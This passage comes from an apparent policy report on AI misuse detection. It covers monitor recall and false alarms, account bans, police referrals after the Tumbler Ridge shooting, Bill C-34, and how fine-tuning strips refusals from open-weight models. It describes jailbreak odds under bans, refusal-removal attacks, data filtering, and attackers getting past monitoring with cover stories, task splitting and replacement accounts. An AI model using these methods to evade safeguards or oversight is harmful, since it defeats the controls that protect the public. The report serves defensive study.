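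The estimated total can also be too high. If the detector is good at finding malware and the tips mostly concern romance scams, few people will be on both lists. The provider can reduce this problem by estimating each kind of misuse separately. It also has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person. If it recognised only 20 of the 40 matches, it would estimate 2,000 abusers instead of 1,000. And if a tip leads to a ban before the detector has had time to flag the account, the provider should run the detector on the saved logs. Otherwise it will count as missed an abuser the detector might have caught.

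A third list would help show whether the first two are independent. But for biological weapons, the lists may be too short for any of this to work. If one list has three names and the other has two, with no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

### Why jailbreak tests are easier to repeat

Abuse detection has no equivalent of the repeatable tests used for prevention. In those tests, two teams can send the same prompts to the same model, use the same grader and expect similar results. FAR.AI, for example, could compare four companies' models by the cost of breaking them. An outsider who staged abuse on real accounts to test detection would break the provider's rules and learn only whether he lost the accounts, not how the provider had detected him. Real abusers also change their methods, so an estimate of recall from March may be wrong by June.

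But a jailbreak test usually leaves out what happens to the user's account. Take the filter that lets through 4.4% of attempts, and suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of an immediate and permanent ban. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

0.044 / (0.044 + 0.956 × 0.05)

or about 48%. If the chance of a ban is 20%, he succeeds only 19% of the time. A test of the filter alone would give both providers the same score. Bans do less if he can come back, however. With one replacement account, his chance in the first case goes back up to 73%.

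A provider could publish results from a standard jailbreak test and from a test in which testers use planted accounts and face bans. The difference between the results would show how much the provider's enforcement adds to its filters.

### What providers have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such figures. Article 15 requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only May to December 2025 and the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The company notes that the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that the company has filed a report for all of 2025.

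Accuracy is a weak measure when abuse is rare. If 100 conversations in 100,000 are abusive, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. A provider could calculate an error rate from the decisions it later reversed, but that would leave out the abuse it missed. Article 15 does not require providers to plant test accounts or estimate how much abuse they failed to find.

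Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public transparency page estimates prevalence, recall or response time. The revenue figure in Anthropic's prospectus, which the company produced for prospective investors, comes closer to measuring prevalence than anything on those pages. The clearest calls for staged tests have come from researchers such as Clymer and colleagues and Redwood Research, but no provider has to follow their proposals.

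An outside auditor could take all three measurements if a provider cooperated. It would choose the random sample itself, so the provider could not leave out awkward cases, and it would plant accounts without telling the staff who look for abusers. It could also compare tips from several providers without showing any of them the others' lists. Planted accounts would be the easiest to start with, because the auditor would not have to read any real user's conversations.

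## False alarms, privacy and reports to the police

An auditor can test a monitor with planted accounts, but using it every day requires examining what real customers write. Nearly all of these customers have done nothing wrong, and the monitor's mistakes harm them.

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, only one of which is abusive, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor will flag about 1,000 harmless queries and, at best, the one abusive query. The chance that any given flag is correct is

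rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, or the share of queries that are abusive. Here the chance is about one in 1,000, even with perfect recall. If 100 of the million queries were abusive, about one flag in eleven would be correct. The same monitor is therefore much more useful against common abuse, such as scams, than against weapons projects.

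Reading 1,000 flagged queries at three minutes each takes 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss the real one. The false positive rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the flags to be correct.

If the monitor blocked these queries instead, the harmless users would know and could reword the request, complain or try another company. A user whose flagged conversation goes to a reviewer may never learn that a stranger has read about their illness or divorce. The user usually loses only one answer to a mistaken refusal, but a mistaken flag can lead to a ban and, in rare cases, a visit from the police.

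### Fewer alarms for people to read

Providers can reduce false alarms by scoring whole accounts. Suppose the million queries come from 100,000 accounts that each send ten a day, and the same person sends the abusive query every day. Over 30 days, the monitor raises about 30,000 false alarms. That is an average of 0.3 per harmless account, and fewer than two accounts would get five or more by chance. With a recall of 30%, the monitor has a 97% chance of flagging the abuser at least five times. Reviewers could therefore open only the two or three accounts a month with at least five flags. However, the abuser's fifth flag would not come until about day 17 on average.

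However, some users set off more false alarms than others. If 100 of the accounts belong to biologists whose harmless queries set off the monitor 5% of the time, each biologist will average 15 flags a month. Nearly all 100 will reach the threshold, and reviewers will spend most of their time on these biologists' harmless queries. The provider could set a higher threshold for biologists, but an abuser would then have a reason to pose as a biologist.

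Examining a whole account can also reveal misuse that no single request shows. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers and request quotes. Each request looked mundane, but the goods were probably meant for Russian government and defence customers. However, linking accounts exposes more harmless work to investigators. Of nine accounts that Anthropic connected to a Russian team writing software for attack drones, eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

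Staged review further reduces how much people have to read. A slower, more capable model could examine each of the 1,000 daily flags alongside the surrounding conversation. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, people would have to read about ten flags a day. It would also dismiss some real cases. If the first monitor found 90% of abuse and the second model kept 90% of that, the two together would catch 81%. The second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

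Better classifiers can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more abuse. The Indian Express article *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a tool for finding sexual images of children. In early tests, the tool flagged 48% fewer images but found just as many abusive ones. If 20 of every 100 images flagged before had been abusive, false alarms would have fallen from 80 to 32.

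### When the text does not show intent

Further review helps only if the conversation shows what the user is trying to do. Conversations about biology often don't, as four cases in Anthropic's September report illustrate.

The bird flu researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Knowing which mutations matter could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early if it arose naturally, or help someone create one. He disguised his location and used a privacy-focused email service with a randomly generated username. That looks suspicious, but anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to disguise their location to use it.

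The grant application on orthopoxviruses proposed finding a gene that helps the virus shut down an immune defence, then confirming that the virus is weaker in mice after the gene is removed. Anthropic points out that this knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. A reviewer could understand every step of the experiment and still not know how anyone would use the result.

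One of the two toxin researchers was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but his catalogue of venoms also included molecules that paralyse. The other told Claude to be vague about the identities of his toxins in progress reports for a national research programme. He may have been hiding weapons work or protecting unpublished research. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it didn't have to establish either man's intent. Someone doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken those rules.

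Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk. Even a scientist's honest account of his purpose can mislead. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Most of the roughly 35 research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day sweep were ordinary civilian science. The company describes some of the others as having notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve good or harmful ends, but doesn't say how many.

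A provider that blocks a topic for everyone doesn't have to judge each scientist, but it refuses vaccine researchers along with weapon makers. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology questions on its recent models because it can no longer show that the models would give little help to a skilled user doing dangerous research. In an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to leaving such decisions to companies, which he describes as making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

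### Summaries and missing records

Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in December 2024, limits how much of people's conversations the company's analysts see. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Analysts see summaries only for groups above a minimum size.

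Clio is well suited to finding coordinated abuse. The dating-app studio's thousands of invented singles followed similar instructions, so their conversations would probably form a noticeable group. One person planning a biological attack probably would not, because the minimum group size that protects the privacy of someone with a rare illness would also hide the plan. A provider still needs ordinary classifiers to find someone planning an attack alone. It also has to look at particular accounts before banning anyone, so Clio's summaries reduce human reading without eliminating it. The summaries also don't satisfy people who object to software analysing their conversations at all.

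Monitoring can expose people who never chose the provider. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, it found names, email addresses and company data belonging to people who thought they were using a different model.

Reviewers have even less evidence when a customer has a zero data retention agreement. A hospital or law firm may need one to protect patients or clients, and Clio excludes organisations with such agreements. The provider could still keep a count of flags without the text. Reviewers would then know that an account had reached five flags but not whether they were false alarms, so they would have to ask the customer to explain or ban the account on the count alone.

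The virologists' platform in the chikungunya case exploited this gap. A provider could insist on keeping records only for its most dangerous capabilities, so that a hospital could still use an ordinary model without leaving records.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, she shot her mother and sibling at home before killing an educator and five students. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

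O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The company's automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to ban it and refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, also reports that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities.

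After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had missed it.

At the time, OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before it would report a user to the police. It explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting people raises privacy concerns. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. But requiring an imminent threat rules out reports made early, when the police would have the most time to intervene.

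O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer them, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

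The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier, but Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, the company had a chance to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Solomon later said OpenAI would re-examine such cases, although BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this.

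### How much certainty a report should require

Banning an account and calling the police are very different interventions, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a call. People disagree about how much stronger that evidence should be. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and five of the users will later attack someone. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen under three rules.

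| Rule for reporting | Reports a year | Future attackers reported | Extra reports per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated target, means and time | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Any sign of a real plan | 1,000 | 4 | 400 |
| All flagged violent talk | 10,000 | 5 | 9,000 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one identifies two more attackers, but it also adds 798 reports about people who would not have attacked anyone. Moving to the last rule gives the police another 9,000 reports and identifies one more attacker. Someone could reasonably accept the first change and reject the second. Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed for such a table, and the companies don't know how many of the people they didn't report went on to attack someone.

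Even a correct report may not prevent an attack. In Tumbler Ridge, police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, but the guns were later returned. OpenAI's information might have changed how police saw the danger, or it might have added little.

A report is easier to justify when the user threatens a particular person. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, the Ukrainian site bzh.life's summary of a story in the German newspaper Bild, describes a man who told ChatGPT he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. A court later put him on probation for eight years and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun.

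Opponents of broader reporting worry that routine scanning would turn AI companies into what Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, calls "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Users might also become less open. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop discussing them if they expect the police to come, and then the model can't point them to support.

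But a provider may be the only one to have seen a warning. Banning the user without telling anyone leaves the danger in place, and the provider may no longer be able to monitor the person. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

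OpenAI has also chosen to share less information about past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the new limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. A historian or journalist will therefore get a less detailed answer. This inconveniences many harmless users, but it doesn't require any of them to explain themselves to the police.

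### What Canadian law would change

Soon after the shooting, federal ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols quickly, according to The Logic. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and the number of notifications they made.

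Bill C-34's chatbot provisions do not require a company to notify the police, although later regulations could add measures for emergencies. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill also doesn't impose a general duty to search for harmful content.

British Columbia wanted a national reporting threshold. In Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026), Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, says that OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and had made "an egregious human error". OpenAI instead describes reviewers applying a threshold that it has since changed. Better training might be enough if staff misapplied a sound rule, but if the rule was wrong, the bill would still leave each company to write its own rule.

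Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rejects a duty to report every disturbing conversation because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But he objects to a private threshold that nobody can examine, and wants regulators to inspect the evidence that safeguards work. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies towards excessive caution. Publishing the number of notifications could add to that pressure, because a company with a low number might look negligent after an attack.

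None of this is law yet. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). On 1 December, Miller said he was open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026).

The courts may act separately. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that it should have alerted the police. Families and survivors have also brought claims. No court has found OpenAI responsible.

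OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure for comparison but plans regular reports from early 2027. To show whether its threshold for referrals is right, OpenAI would also need to report how many referrals led the police to a real threat, how many were false alarms, and how many known attackers it had flagged but not referred. The reporting rules in Bill C-34 cover the number and circumstances of notifications but not what the police found, though regulations could add that.

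## What is left when model weights are published

OpenAI could consider reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker only because her messages had passed through its servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that determine how it responds, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that the developer cannot monitor.

### What the developer gives up

The man who wanted a program to steal saved passwords would find it much easier to use an open-weight model. He would download it instead of opening an account, so no company would check his identity or payment card. His requests would never reach the developer's classifiers, and he could leave out any filter that came with the download. If the model wrote the program, the developer would have no log for an investigator to read. Because the developer wouldn't know he existed, it couldn't ban him, look for his other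 accounts or warn other companies.

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can also avoid later repairs. When Anthropic retrains a classifier, the change applies to everyone whose requests pass through it. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The developer can't recall copies that other people have already made. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

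The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could restrict access to its model if a jailbreak defeated the safeguards. The developer of an open model cannot do this after release, so it has to judge the risk correctly beforehand.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A published model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against several kinds of tampering. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing help. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability.

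Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to make them harder to misuse, but it did not protect them. Research on tamper resistance often reports that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights. Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Published defences against jailbreaks have a similar record.

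One likely reason is that safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring the ability back. A company can also weaken the refusals by accident when it adapts an open model to its own documents.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

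A language model first listed telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software then searched the training text for documents containing two or more of these terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all such documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% were removed in that phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

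The researchers measured what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Such tests can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

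The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle for attackers may be getting good training data. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

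A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the supplied text much less useful to the model. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

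This weakness is less serious than it may seem, because someone who has found the right paper can read it himself. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a model that can explain it or connect it with others may still help him considerably. The provider of a closed model could take advantage of the same weakness by keeping the knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted customers.

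OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from. But *Deep Ignorance* used small models that could not compete with other open models of their size, so it doesn't show that strict filtering would work as well on the most capable models.

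Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Weapons biology depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot remove tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. Scammers need only fluent, friendly prose, and intruders rely heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer could not filter out either of these abilities without ruining the model for everyone else.

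### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot respond after release can at least find out beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make its model. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss by trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to perform as well as possible in biology or computer security.

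In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored below o3, one of the company's closed models, on all but one test, where it scored a point higher. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model. The security training achieved little. The altered model scored below o3 in hacking contests, and neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field.

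The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same dangerous training, and they might have scored higher with it. The researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. People will still have the weights years later, when better training methods may be available. A provider can repeat this kind of test on a closed model and restrict the model if the results get worse, but OpenAI cannot withdraw the gpt-oss weights if a later test shows they are dangerous.

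*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends treating this kind of test as necessary before release. Governments can also run tests, but they may have little influence over what happens next. In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones.

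### How far open models are behind

The less capable open models are, the less an attacker gains by switching to one. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that this gap was slightly wider than the October 2025 estimate of about three months.

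The lag is longer in computer security. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In long simulated attacks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in computer security at six to seven months in October 2026, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3.

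A few months can make a large difference when closed models are improving quickly. When Kimi K3 was assessed, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. Those American models also gained full control of the targeted software in about 20 of 41 tests, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a real company would have been harder to attack.

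Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help most when failures don't alert the target.

### Whether open models set a ceiling

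In the earlier invented example, a novice who keeps trying for 90 days has a 3% chance of success with an unguarded model and a 1% chance with safeguards. Suppose an open model would give him a 2% chance. If the provider's safeguards lead him to switch to it, they reduce his chance only from 3% to 2%. Stronger safeguards won't reduce it further, because he has already stopped using the provider's model. As open models improve, his chance rises towards 3% and the safeguards make less difference.

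This is the argument that open models limit what a provider's defences can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, interprets the UK institute's results similarly in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), warning that the models companies can control are losing their lead over those anyone can download. His company sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the question, but the institute itself similarly concluded that defenders have little time to prepare.

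How much the ceiling matters depends on whether attackers switch models. Some do, like the operator who sent his virologists' riskier prompts to more permissive models. Others kept using Claude through stolen keys, resellers and thousands of replacement accounts, although they could have downloaded an open model. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient, and a provider's defences still help against them.

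Providers may also have some influence over the lag. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all publish weights, of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. If the accusation is right and the copying helps them catch up, detecting it gives everyone more time before comparable models become freely available.

Supporters of open release point out that a new model may add little to what people can already download. If an existing open model gives the novice a 2% chance and the new one gives him 2.1%, withholding the new one prevents very little. OpenAI reasoned this way when it released gpt-oss, and also judged that the model was not very dangerous in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison alone. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would raise the novice's chance from 2% to 3%, even though each looked harmless compared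 with the one before it.

Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, which avoids the conflict between monitoring and privacy. Researchers can study the weights directly, and users can rely on a model that no company can change or withdraw. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

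### Defences that don't depend on the model

The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through companies that host them. A host can keep logs, run classifiers and ban customers much as a closed provider can. But a banned customer can take the same model to another host, or rent servers and run it himself. The company renting out the servers may see only that they are busy. People also need hosts less as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best available performance within a year.

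Sites that distribute models can remove versions that people have modified to stop refusing harmful requests. This makes these versions harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't affect the copies people already have.

Other organisations can stop the harm without knowing which model the attacker used. Banks, email services and social networks already do this with fraud, spam and fake accounts. A firm that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying. This screening is especially important for biological weapons, because it applies after the model has given its answer but before anyone has made anything. However, an attacker can look for a firm that doesn't check.

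In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should put more effort into such defences. Controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers can build it, and such control also blocks beneficial uses. They therefore recommend reducing the harm a capability does once it is widely available. They divide the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a romance scam, that could mean prosecuting the organisers, delaying large transfers to new recipients and refunding victims. Wallace and colleagues also call for more investment in society's resilience, because they expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level.

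The lag gives defenders time to do this work. Suppose that organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months after a closed model reveals a type of weakness. If an open model can exploit it four months later, a quarter of the systems are still exposed. If the lag is seven months, only about 9% are. The extra three months would therefore prevent many attacks if organisations kept making repairs, but would only postpone them if organisations did nothing.

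Sometimes defenders will have to move faster than they do now. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the update containing them. No provider could have banned an attacker who ran the model on their own machines. Browser makers could still protect their users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

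## Why robustness research left out accounts and enforcement

A developer that has published a model's weights has no accounts to close, so it can work only on the model itself. Much of the research on robustness treated every model as if this were true of it, including models that people could reach only through a company's servers. Researchers tested whether an input fooled the model but seldom asked who had sent it, what resources the attempt had taken, or what the company would do next.

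Some robustness research still leaves out accounts and enforcement. The 2026 survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* divides defences for language models into those that filter or rewrite the prompt and those that fine-tune the model, and banning the user fits neither group.

Accounts and enforcement were missing mainly from technical research, and even there the omission was never complete. Policy researchers had been writing about users and accounts for years. Clifford lists monitoring and bans alongside refusal training in his overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a 2023 paper from the same organisation, considers limits on who can use a model and ways to trace an output back to its user.

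### From pictures to prompts

Jailbreak research took its setup from work on image classifiers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces that work to the discovery, at first unrelated to security, that tiny changes to a picture could mislead a classifier. Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors then proposed a simple measure, the number of mistakes a classifier makes when a picture can be changed in any way up to a fixed size. They meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems.

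In symbols, a classifier's error under attack is

average over test pictures (x, y) of 1[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ no larger than ε

where x is a picture, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker looks for the most damaging change δ within the size limit ε, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Nothing here stands for a user, an account or a price. The defender trains the classifier once and cannot change it after seeing the attack.

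Jailbreak researchers adapted the setup used to study attacks on image classifiers. In the original setup, an attacker makes a small change to an image so that the model mislabels it. In the jailbreak version, the attacker disguises a forbidden request so that the model gives a harmful answer. Jailbreak researchers dropped the limit on the size of the change, which made the attacks more realistic, but they often kept the rest of the setup, which left out accounts and enforcement.

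| | Usual image test | Usual jailbreak test | Deployed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | One altered picture | One disguised request or conversation | Many requests, perhaps from several accounts |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer | A finished project or a paying victim |
| What it costs him | Nothing, or a number of queries | Nothing, or a number of attempts | Money, time and the risk of prosecution |
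| What the defender does next | Nothing | Nothing | Bans, repairs and warnings to others |

### Stop signs and phishing pages

Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that most papers on defending image classifiers studied "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. They knew of well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, but of none that had used them to secure a real system. Some papers warned that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misread it, but knocking the sign over would be easier, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

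The reviewers also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual rules. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

They also objected to ignoring what a real defender would do. A social network might ban someone the first time he uploads a forbidden picture, so it may be unrealistic to assume he can test thousands. A defender who sees an attack can also train on it, as Peng and colleagues later did with jailbreaks. The usual rules instead required a defence to withstand all future attacks without being updated. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how those rules applied to deployed systems.

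Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect a model's output, and many published attacks use it to find the most damaging change. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from such attacks. A security company also gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found evasion tricks that were decades old.

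This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A well-designed attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not be among those the detector was unsure about. The researchers say they cannot yet prove the point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their finding of no concrete evidence that attackers use gradients to evade detection.

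Published cases of language model misuse mostly fit their account. Two involved tricks that require no mathematics. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 claimed to work for security firms, and the Iranian operator split his work into small web-development tasks.

In Facebook's spam system, another of their cases, the first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its verdict, which makes trial and error harder. A researcher who tested only the bottom model would learn little about the defenses a spammer has to get past.

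### A defence that counted accounts

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) included accounts in its evaluation. The paper considers an attacker who cannot see inside an image classifier, so he submits thousands of nearly identical pictures and watches how the label changes. The sequence looks suspicious even though any one picture may look innocent.

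Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a compressed record of each account's recent pictures. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures its average distance from the 50 most similar pictures in the record. If the average is too small, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They then counted how many times it caught an attacker before he produced one misleading picture, which is roughly the number of accounts he would need.

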